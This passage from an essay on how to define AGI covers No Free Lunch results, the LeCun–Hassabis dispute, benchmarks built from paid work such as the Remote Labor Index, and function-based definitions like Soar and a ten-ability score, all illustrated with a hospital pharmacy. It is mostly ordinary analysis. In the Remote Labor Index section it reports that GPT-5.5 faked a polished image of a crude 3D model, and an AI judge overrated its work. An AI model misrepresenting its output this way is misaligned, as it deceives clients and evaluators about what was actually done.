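Goldblum and colleagues looked for such regularities in real data using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Of all the strings of a given length, at most about two in a million have a program that is shorter than the string by 20 bits or more, so random data can almost never be compressed that much. Real data sets compress far more. The researchers also took tables of figures on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural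 networks designed for pictures. The images showed nothing recognizable, yet the networks learned from them well enough for the researchers to prove meaningful limits on their errors on new cases. The preference for simple patterns built into a design for one domain was also useful in others.

This is good evidence that one method can work in many domains, but other theorems limit the argument. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) covers a form of the result that involves no averaging, so it holds whether or not the world is a uniform draw. Every learner fails on some tasks where another learner succeeds. In the table, "guess the same as a" fails in both middle rows, where "guess the opposite" is always right. A general system can therefore be good at a great many things, but not at everything that is learnable.

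In a 2007 passage that Wang quotes in his online introduction, Wang and Goertzel wrote that AGI means a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not one that can solve all kinds of problems. By this definition, a general system need not be the best at every task from the start. Taken literally, the definition is still too strong, unless "proper experience" includes lessons from a teacher who already knows the answer. Their later wording, that a general system can deal with various environments but not necessarily all possible ones, is safer.

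The condition about experience also matters in practice. Lattimore and Hutter imagine a learner that always adopts the simplest rule consistent with its examples. It has to label the sixteen four-digit strings of 0s and 1s, and the correct label is the string's first digit. If the learner is given only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule is that every label is 0, so it gets the other eight wrong. If someone chooses the examples by tossing a coin, the learner will very probably find the right rule. An adaptive ordering system that has data only from quiet summers could make the same kind of mistake in its first winter.

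### LeCun's denial and Hassabis's answer

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports how two of the best-known people in AI quarrelled publicly about generality in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. We seem general to ourselves, he said, but this is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because we don't have enough memory to search through many sequences of moves.

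Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He called brains "extremely general". He accepted the practical lesson of No Free Lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he said that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models approximate such a system. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

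Hassabis has the stronger argument about the term. Hardly anyone who works on AGI uses it to mean a system with no weaknesses, so LeCun's examples of human weakness don't show that it is meaningless. The invention of chess is also a stronger example than skill at chess, because it shows how far people can go beyond what evolution prepared them for.

His argument from computability is less convincing. An ordinary computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, but the hospital's fixed ordering routine runs on one and isn't a general learner. Being able to run a program doesn't mean being able to find the right one from experience, and no learner can find every pattern that some other learner could.

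LeCun and Hassabis may disagree more about the word than about what matters. The Decoder reports that LeCun later said people show intelligence when they solve new problems without any prior training. He cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". Wang quotes Piaget to make a similar point in his case for adaptive systems. Hassabis was not defending the systems of the time, which he called "nowhere near" human-level AGI in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

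### General and specialised systems in practice

Many AI researchers used to assume that a specialised system would beat a general one at its speciality. Several results from OpenAI and others have made this less certain.

An early example is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), about two models, o1 and o3, which are now long out of date. OpenAI's researchers gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and designed a contest procedure in which it wrote thousands of solutions to each part of a problem and hand-made rules picked which ones to submit. It scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, around the middle of the field. The researchers later gave the same problems to o3 without any rules made for the contest, and it scored about 396, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

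This was a success for general training over hand-made strategy, but the comparison was not controlled. o3 was a newer model with more training, and programming was a large part of what OpenAI had trained it to do. Nobody can tell from the result how o3 would have done against an equally new model with its own contest procedure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) applied general models to work that specialised biology models usually do. The models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on their designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News, summarising a news report in Nature. But specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the general model did not replace them. This resembles Wang's comparison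 of hands and tools, with a general system using specialised ones where they are better.

Controlling a robot is a harder test of generality for a model first trained on text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a system not built to control robots, but a hospital would not let a robot carry medicines if it failed about four times in ten.

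Narrow systems continue to succeed, sometimes with stronger evidence behind them than general systems have. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish breast screening trial in *The Lancet*. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to have their images read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could have been due to chance. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that researchers in AAAI's study also point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what a specialised system can do for science.

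The results of these tasks can't be compared directly because they are measured in contest points, bound proteins, simulated episodes and detected cancers, each with its own standard of success. The figures of 80.5 for mammograms and 61 for robots don't show that AI is better at mammograms, and adding up the examples wouldn't show whether general or specialised systems are better. A fair comparison would give a general and a specialised system the same task, budget and information. The hospital could do this with its past orders, including those from months when a supplier failed or a ward opened.

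### Should the whole field aim at AGI?

AI researchers disagree about what their field as a whole should pursue. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want it to stop treating AGI as its "north star", the one goal that guides everyone's work. They describe several traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. People who use the term seem to agree on a goal when they don't. Vague goals lead to bad science, because nobody can say what result would count against a claim. Researchers present choices about which abilities matter as technical, though these choices are partly political and ethical. Money, fashion and luck can promote a goal that has little merit, and can also lead the field to neglect a good one, as it did with neural networks for decades. Many of the people and disciplines that AGI would affect have no say in the goal.

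The remaining trap, which they call "generality debt", bears most directly on the choice between general and narrow goals. Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that make more work later. Generality debt arises when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The hospital's managers would do this if they bought an "AGI" because they couldn't agree on what the pharmacy needed. The word "general" makes the decision easy to put off, since it can refer to the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts, its success on unfamiliar data, or several other things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers instead set many specific goals and let more people help choose them.

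They also consider the reply that the field should keep AGI as its goal and define it better. They admit they can't rule this out, and credit Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind with a serious attempt. But they think people are attracted to AGI largely because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the term now carries too much hype for careful definitions to help. If the field must have a single goal, they would prefer it to be supporting and benefiting human beings.

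I think many AGI researchers would say the better reply is that a general goal can itself be specific. "A system that can take over a new ward's orders, with no reprogramming, and make at most two extra mistakes" is more exact than "benefit human beings". Pluralism also supports letting some projects pursue general systems, particularly as the neglect of neural networks shows what happens when a field gives up on an approach too early. Some generality debt is also worth taking on, because when the managers can't foresee what they will need, they can't avoid the debt by deciding now. The argument of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is strong against making an undefined AGI the aim of the whole field, but much weaker against a single project that defines the term exactly.

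Researchers seemed unenthusiastic about a race to AGI when AAAI surveyed them for its March 2025 report. O'Donovan and colleagues quote its finding that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI. A general system could also have an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, so this result doesn't show a preference for narrow AI. Most respondents (70%) opposed pausing AGI research until safety mechanisms were in place, although 82% thought that any AGI developed by a private company should be under public control.

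The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds were mainly affiliated with a university or similar institution, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the figures on AGI probably describe fewer than 475 people, and perhaps those with the strongest views. 76% thought that scaling up the approaches of the day was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered more than a year before GPT-6 Astra, and AAAI's figures don't show how many of them would say the same now.

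## Defining the goal by capability: problems and jobs

The hospital can state its goal as a set of problems the system has to solve, whether it wants a narrow system or a general one. This is a capability definition, and most buyers would probably try it first. Marvin Minsky gave one in 1985, when he wrote that by intelligence he meant what people usually mean, "the ability to solve hard problems". Wang grants that this makes sense, since people judge one another's intelligence by the problems they can solve.

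In his notation, a computer C resembles a person H in capability if there are moments i and j at which

pᵢ(C) ≈ pⱼ(H), aᵢ(C) ≈ aⱼ(H)

Here pᵢ(C) is what the computer perceives at moment i, and aᵢ(C) is what it does at that moment. For simplicity, one percept represents a whole problem and one action represents a whole solution. Suppose the chief pharmacist once heard that a factory had stopped making an antibiotic, and ordered the drug from another firm. If the hospital's system receives similar news three years later and places a similar order, it matches her on that problem. Unlike the formula for behaviour, this one compares single moments, so what either of them did earlier doesn't matter.

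The formula doesn't specify which problems to include. Minsky's word "hard" doesn't help much, because multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator.

### Writing the goal down

To turn the definition into a goal, the managers have to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, the pass mark, and how much each task counts. The business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) made most of these choices when he defined AGI, for the purposes of his essay *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, as an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. OpenAI's charter defines the tasks as economically valuable work instead.

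The pharmacy's managers could take their tasks from last year's records at similar hospitals, which the supplier hasn't seen. They could compare the system with pharmacists who have at least five years' experience and who get the same records and the same time. (It would score higher against new graduates.) A decision passes if two senior pharmacists, who don't know whether a person or the system made it, accept it as at least as good as the human one. Suppose the results are as follows:

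| Task | Decisions | Accepted | Pharmacist's time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine orders | 1,000 | 980 | 2 minutes |
| Stock near its expiry date | 100 | 90 | 3 minutes |
| Finding a substitute | 20 | 5 | 3 hours |

If every decision counts equally, the system scores 1,075 out of 1,120, or 96%. If the three kinds of task count equally, it scores 71%. If each decision is weighted by the time a pharmacist takes to make it, the system scores 3,130 minutes out of 5,900, or 53%. If a contract requires 90% overall, the system would pass under the first rule and fail under the other two, so the supplier has good reason to propose the first.

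The managers could avoid the argument by requiring 90% on each kind of task, which the system would fail because it finds an acceptable substitute only a quarter of the time. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, similarly requires "human-capable AGI" to be at least as good as people in every major aspect of human intelligence. He prefers this term to the usual "human-level AGI" because computers already far exceed people at tasks such as arithmetic, so a machine that at least matched people at everything would greatly surpass them at many things.

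### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal at length, including Nilsson's plan to use the job classifications of America's Job Bank. The examples on Nilsson's lecture slides cover both office and manual work, with jobs such as receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner and housekeeping cleaner.

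The test has two practical advantages. AI researchers did not choose the list of jobs, and employers already have standards for acceptable work. But "the fraction of jobs" can mean several things. Suppose a hospital employs 70 clerks at $30,000 a year, 25 nurses at $80,000 and 5 surgeons at $400,000, for a total of $6.1 million in wages. Three different systems could each do one of these jobs:

| Work the system can do | Share of job types | Share of workers | Share of wages |
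|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' | 33% | 70% | 34% |
| Nurses' | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Surgeons' | 33% | 5% | 33% |

The three systems are about equal when measured by wages, but when measured by workers, the clerical system scores fourteen times as high as the surgical one. Someone worried about unemployment would want to count workers, while a company deciding what to sell might count wages. Counting job types seems closest to what people mean by generality, but that count depends on how the jobs are classified. If the hospital divides its clerks into billing, admissions and records clerks, the clerical system can do three of five job types, and its score rises to 60% even though the system hasn't changed.

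Another choice is whether to count whole jobs or parts of them. A machine that could do only 90% of the work in every job would score 90% if we counted hours, but zero if we counted whole jobs. The word "acceptably" also leaves room for argument about price. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

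### Google DeepMind's levels

"Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, doesn't reduce capability to a single fraction. It grades how well a system performs separately from how broad its abilities are. The resulting grid has a narrow and a general column, and these rows above "no AI":

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
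|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The grid makes it easy to describe a program like Deep Blue, which was extremely good at one thing. It compares systems with skilled adults, so a chess program has to compete with people who play chess. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks those are and how many a system must master, so anyone who uses the grid has to choose the tasks and their weights.

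### Tests built from paid work

Several groups now test AI systems on samples of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations, mostly done on a computer, from the sectors that contribute most to America's gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on which Claude Fable 5 ranked first that June with a score of 1932. This score is relative to other models' scores and doesn't measure the share of human work a model can do.

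Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it was a mistake to choose occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven, so tests meant to track the best models should focus on the areas where those models will matter most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven domains, such as chip design, law and materials science, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection may suit a company deciding which model to pay for, but it's a poor basis for claiming generality, because generality also covers the omitted work.

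The test closest to Nilsson's idea is the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, developed by Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety. The researchers collected projects from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, including the client's brief, the files, the finished product, the hours worked and the price. They kept 240 of the 550 projects they started with. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's product with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's product as at least as good.

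At the launch of the RLI, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) compares the 41.3% score with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and warns that it doesn't mean AI will remove 41.3% of the world's jobs.

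Some of the rise to 15.8% may not be due to better models. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety later raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticised the work until it found no more faults or the money ran out. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but $150 is not far below what the median client paid a person.

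A system's score here also depends on how the projects are weighted. Scale Labs reports both the share of projects a system completes and the total price of those projects. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, and the whole set is worth $143,991. A system that completed only the cheaper half would therefore score 50% by project count but earn no more than about a sixth of the money.

The results also complicate Minsky's definition. Current models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled professional. Across these projects, the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for a machine.

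Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human grades for older models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.25%. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had produced a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of it. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but an AI judge that can't use the software reliably may miss it.

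Whether a system counts as able to do a job depends on the pass mark, since it can earn many points for work that an employer would still send back. The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on eleven tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

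Even a perfect score would not show that a machine could take over someone's job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (February 2026) reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a third benchmark. They expected progress on these benchmarks to go with real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained to represent a whole profession. The pharmacist, for example, often starts with a vague complaint from a ward and has to work out what the task is.

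### Objections to defining AI by problems

Wang asks why the problems on such a list should require intelligence when others don't. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford suggested in 1995 that all of computer science is part of AI, but then "intelligence" adds nothing to "computing". This doesn't matter to the hospital, which needs its problems solved whatever the solution is called. It matters more to researchers, because different problems usually need different methods, and a field that shares only a list of problems is unlikely to develop a common theory.

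A list of problems for AGI also has to represent problems that aren't on it. Pollsters do this by sampling at random. If the RLI's 240 projects were a random sample of remote freelance work, a score of 41.3% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. But the projects come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the RLI excludes work that requires direct contact with a client. The score is therefore good evidence about projects of this kind, weaker evidence about freelance work as a whole, and very little evidence about jobs such as nursing.

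Some people define AI as using computers to solve problems that only the human mind can solve. Once a program solves one, the problem no longer qualifies, so "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", a saying Wang attributes to Douglas Hofstadter and Roger Schank. No project could ever reach such a goal, but this is easy to remedy by fixing the list of problems before the work starts and not changing it afterwards.

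Nilsson's test needs the same remedy, because jobs change. If the hospital gives its clerical work to a machine and stops employing clerks, the machine's score falls from 70% of workers to zero, since it can't do the work of anyone who remains. The computer scientist Ernest Davis observes that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of taking over what people did. In that case, comparing it with the old jobs may be irrelevant to how useful it is.

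Under a capability definition, a program that tries every possibility can also get full marks. Wang notes that most people wouldn't call such a program intelligent, even when it solves the problem perfectly. A time limit excludes many brute-force programs. Suppose a program has to decide which of 40 medicines a hospital should order this week. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that checked a million a second would need almost 13 days. With 60 medicines it would need more than 36,000 years. But some brute-force programs still finish in time, and more will as computers get faster. Someone who defines AI by capability has to accept that these programs are as intelligent as anything else with the same score. This doesn't matter to the hospital, but it departs from ordinary usage, and closeness to ordinary usage was one of Carnap's four requirements.

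Scores also rise when developers train a model for the test. Hong and colleagues compare this to the way a school can teach its pupils to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Scale Labs keeps 230 of its projects private to prevent models from learning the answers. The hospital could take a stronger precaution by testing the system on orders from months after the supplier delivered it. Neither precaution stops a developer from training on thousands of similar tasks. Such training is fine if the buyer wants exactly those tasks done, but it makes the score a worse guide to how the model performs on other tasks.

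Exams written for people have a related weakness. Davis explains that they assume everyone who takes them has the basic features of human intelligence. A person who passes a pharmacy exam can almost certainly notice that a box is missing from a delivery, so the examiners don't test for it. A machine might pass the exam but fail to notice the missing box. Testing machines on samples of real work reduces this problem, provided the samples include the parts of the job that nobody thinks to mention.

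### Superhuman capability as a matter of degree

If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, technical progress gradually increases machines' intelligence while people's stays roughly the same. Wang concludes that under this definition machines could, and perhaps inevitably will, become more intelligent than people.

While the person and the machine can each solve a problem that the other can't, the weights given to the problems determine which scores higher. Once the machine can solve everything the person can and more, it scores at least as high as the person under any choice of weights, because no problem has a negative weight.

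Read literally, the capability formula doesn't cover problems that no person has solved, since it requires a solution similar to a person's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, for which there was no human solution aⱼ(H) to compare with theirs. The definition has to require a correct solution, or one at least as good as a person's.

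The other definitions don't extend to superhuman intelligence as easily. Definitions by structure or behaviour make resemblance to people the goal, and a machine can't resemble a person more closely than a perfect copy does. A definition by function allows for a larger memory or faster reasoning than ours, but its list of functions comes from the human mind, so there is no obvious function to add once a machine has them all.

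Wang argues that if AI is defined by a principle, people will have built it only when they understand that principle. It might then solve some problems better than we can, but he expects it to remain comprehensible because it follows a rule we know. He therefore rejects the idea of a "superintelligence" beyond our understanding. That conclusion is doubtful, because Deep Blue's engineers knew exactly how it chose its moves but couldn't have worked out those moves themselves during a game.

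Even with a capability definition, most scales in use stop where superhuman performance begins. Google DeepMind's highest level is for a system that is better than everyone, and the RLI can't go above 100%. Measuring how far a machine has gone beyond people requires adding problems that people can't solve, or comparing the time and money that each solution takes.

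## Defining the goal by function: reasoning, memory, learning

The hospital could instead list the mental abilities its pharmacist uses to solve these problems, such as forecasting, remembering, planning and learning. This is a function definition, which Wang thinks gives AI a better identity than a capability definition. The main difficulty is that engineers who build these abilities one at a time have trouble combining them into a working system.

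In Wang's notation, a computer C resembles a person H in function if there are moments i and j at which

aᵢ(C) = f(pᵢ(C)), aⱼ(H) = g(pⱼ(H)), f ≈ g

Here f is the mapping a computer uses to get from a problem to an answer, and g is the mapping a person uses. A function definition compares f with g, so the computer's problems and answers can be quite different from the person's, whereas a capability definition compares their answers to similar problems.

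Suppose the pharmacist forecasts next week's use of saline by averaging the last three weeks. After weeks of 40, 50 and 60 boxes, she expects 50. A program that repeats the middle figure also gives 50, so it matches her capability on that problem. But after weeks of 40, 50 and 90, she expects 60 and the program still gives 50, so it doesn't have the same function. A program at a small clinic that averages 4, 5 and 9 to forecast 6 does have the same function, although it has never faced her problem or given her answer.

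A tester can't observe f directly and has to infer it from answers. Any finite set of answers fits more than one mapping, so the tester should include problems that the likely wrong mappings would answer incorrectly, such as the one with 90 boxes. Researchers also shouldn't take g too literally, since a tired pharmacist sometimes counts the same delivery twice. They usually aim at an idealised version of the human function, in which "reasoning" means drawing valid conclusions rather than whatever conclusions people happen to draw.

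### Marr's procedure

In 1977 David Marr, best known for his work on vision, described how researchers get a result in AI. They isolate one information-processing problem, work out a theory of it, build an algorithm and show that the algorithm succeeds. The theory covers what has to be computed and why, and the algorithm covers how. *David Marr on two types of information-processing problems* quotes this distinction from one of his essays. One theory can have several algorithms. For example, an ordinary computer and an arrangement of lenses can both split a signal into its frequencies, using different steps.

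The hospital could specify its search for substitutes in this way:

1. **The problem.** The input is a missing medicine, the patient's condition and allergies, and the stock list. The output is another medicine, or "none".
2. **The theory.** A correct substitute is in stock, treats the same condition and is safe for the patient. One with the same active ingredient is better than one without.
3. **The algorithm.** Remove everything unsafe or out of stock, rank what remains, and take the first.
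4. **The demonstration.** Run the program on last year's shortages and have senior pharmacists check its choices.

The managers would then do the same for forecasting, planning and the other functions, much as AI textbooks do chapter by chapter. A list of functions can be far shorter than a list of problems, and it may be useful for jobs that nobody has listed. A good planning function could draw up the pharmacists' rota as well as the ordering schedule, if its designers had not built the theory around medicines.

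### Parts that do not fit together

The best-known warning about this way of working is Brachman's *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (2006), his 2005 presidential address to AAAI. He described a field that had once shared a vision of intelligent machines but had split into specialities with little interest in one another. He feared that this could defeat the purpose of AI. If intelligence comes from many parts that are not intelligent on their own, somebody has to study how the parts interact, and that work had no place in the specialities.

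Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, explained the split differently. He thought that researchers had repeatedly blamed their tools when extravagant predictions failed, and that each new fashion in tools then produced another faction that knew little about the rest. Wang puts more weight on the method, because a researcher who can specify one function in isolation has little reason to consider others that would only complicate the problem.

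A system can fail even when each part does its own job well. For example, a hospital may stock a medicine that keeps for only a week. The wards need 80 doses in half of all weeks and 120 in the other half, and nobody can predict which. The hospital judges its forecasting program by average squared error, so the best forecast is 100 every week. It judges its planning program by whether it meets the forecast at the lowest cost, so the best plan is to order exactly 100. Both programs do as well as possible on their own tests, but the hospital runs out in half of all weeks.

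Improving either program within its current specification will not help. The forecaster has to pass on the probabilities of 80 and 120, and the planner has to accept them and weigh waste against shortages. This supports Wang's view that the difficulties of integration are mainly theoretical, though here the theory is easy to repair once somebody notices the problem. The repair would be much harder with a dozen functions from a dozen research groups.

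Wang's own example is "learning", which in machine learning commonly means running an algorithm on data to produce a model that then solves the problem. He grants that this definition is exact, simple and fruitful in many domains, which are three of Carnap's four requirements, but he thinks it covers only a restricted kind of learning. The hospital's frozen ordering system meets the definition, even though it has learned nothing since its engineers built it. The pharmacist learns while she works, sometimes from a single phone call, and what she learns affects her memory and her plans. A contract that requires a system to "learn" should therefore specify that the system must learn during use and retain what it learns.

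### Three strategies, and one cycle of Soar

Wang distinguishes three strategies for building a complete system. In the hybrid strategy, engineers develop the functions separately and then connect them, but the theories behind the functions may conflict. In the integrated strategy, they design the overall architecture first and then build modules to fit it, so they have to decide early how to divide the mind into functions and coordinate them. In the unified strategy, which Wang follows in his own system, NARS, they start with a core that uses a single technique and extend it, but that technique may not be enough for a complete system.

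Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the oldest and most widely used results of the integrated strategy. It is a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed design of memories and processes that supports all of a mind's functions together. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes its parts. Working memory holds the current situation. Three long-term memories hold skills (as if-then rules), facts and past experiences. Soar acts by repeating one decision cycle, which in a pharmacy might go like this:

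1. **Input.** A message enters working memory: the usual supplier can't deliver an antibiotic.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule that matches the situation fires, many of them at the same time. One works out that the stock will last three days. Others propose possible actions, known as operators: order from a second supplier, use a substitute, or borrow from another hospital. Further rules evaluate the proposals, and one rejects borrowing because the other hospital is short too. The phase ends when no more rules fire.
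3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure compares the evaluations and chooses an operator, if they are sufficient for a choice.
4. **Application.** Rules for the chosen operator carry it out in working memory, for example by writing an order.
5. **Output.** The order goes to the supplier, and the cycle starts again.

The rules in Soar are pieces of knowledge that contribute to choosing and carrying out an action, rather than rival actions themselves. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that in ACT-R, the other long-established architecture, the rules that match compete, and the winner changes the system's state or starts an action.

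In the pharmacy example, two operators remain after the second phase. If no rule prefers either, Soar reaches what Laird calls an impasse. It then creates a substate, a separate workspace in which it runs the same decision cycle to choose between them. There it can simulate the result of each operator. The second supplier needs nine days, so the hospital would run out, whereas the substitute is already on the shelf. This produces a preference for the substitute, which ends the impasse, and the substate disappears.

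Soar then learns from the episode by chunking. It traces the result back to the facts it depended on and turns them into a new rule: if the stock will run out before a supplier can deliver, and a substitute is on the shelf, prefer the substitute. The next time this happens, the rule fires during elaboration and there is no impasse. Planning, reasoning and learning all use the same cycle, so nobody has to connect them afterwards.

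Soar's developers have used it to control more than 20 real robots and to simulate military pilots. An agent called Rosie has learned over 60 games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English. Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents. He gave it "yes" on eight, "partial" on five, and "no" on two, a sense of self and a stock of common sense. He found these ratings too generous, because a few examples of a function don't show that it works across all the tasks an agent might meet, and wrote that on a harsher view many of the "yes" ratings would be only "partial". He thought Soar most lacked the ability to start from a basic set of knowledge and become capable in many areas without close human guidance.

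Laird's warning applies to any definition of AI by function. Saying that a system "can plan" may mean that it has planned something once or that it can plan whatever a person can, and a buyer needs to know which.

### Ten abilities and a score

A newer proposal tries to measure how much of each function a system has. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total:

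| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

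Both models are now old, so the table is more useful for understanding the method than for judging current systems. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a choice, which they made to reward breadth. Other weights could be reasonable.

Although the list names functions, the scores come from tasks. To test memory storage, a tester might ask the model what it discussed with someone yesterday. One reasoning task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback on whether each move was right. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs that researchers infer from the measurements. It also observes that the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory roughly correspond to the subfields in AI textbooks.

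Inferring an ability from success at a task is riskier for machines than for people. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength in one ability masks a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread an enormous file for every question. It may answer correctly, but the rereading takes a lot of computation, and the method breaks down when the work builds up over weeks. The list of abilities could also have gaps, because psychologists found them by studying how people differ and could have missed an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree.

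*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that a developer cannot pass by selecting favourable ones. But it finds that the definition leaves open whether performance when prompted is enough. The hospital would need to settle this, because a system that plans well when asked may still fail to notice that a shortage calls for a plan.

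### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of ten ability scores, so a system that scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth gets a total of 81%. If the missing ability is long-term memory storage, the system forgets every conversation, yet its total looks close to complete. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

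Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants an average that punishes such gaps. One candidate is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the whole product zero. The two averages respond very differently as the weak ability improves:

| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% |
| 1% | 81.1% | 57% |
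| 10% | 82% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

The arithmetic mean is barely affected by the missing ability. The geometric mean is too sensitive to it, rising from 0% to 57% when memory goes from useless to nearly useless.

Fourati therefore combines a whole family of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, each member has the form

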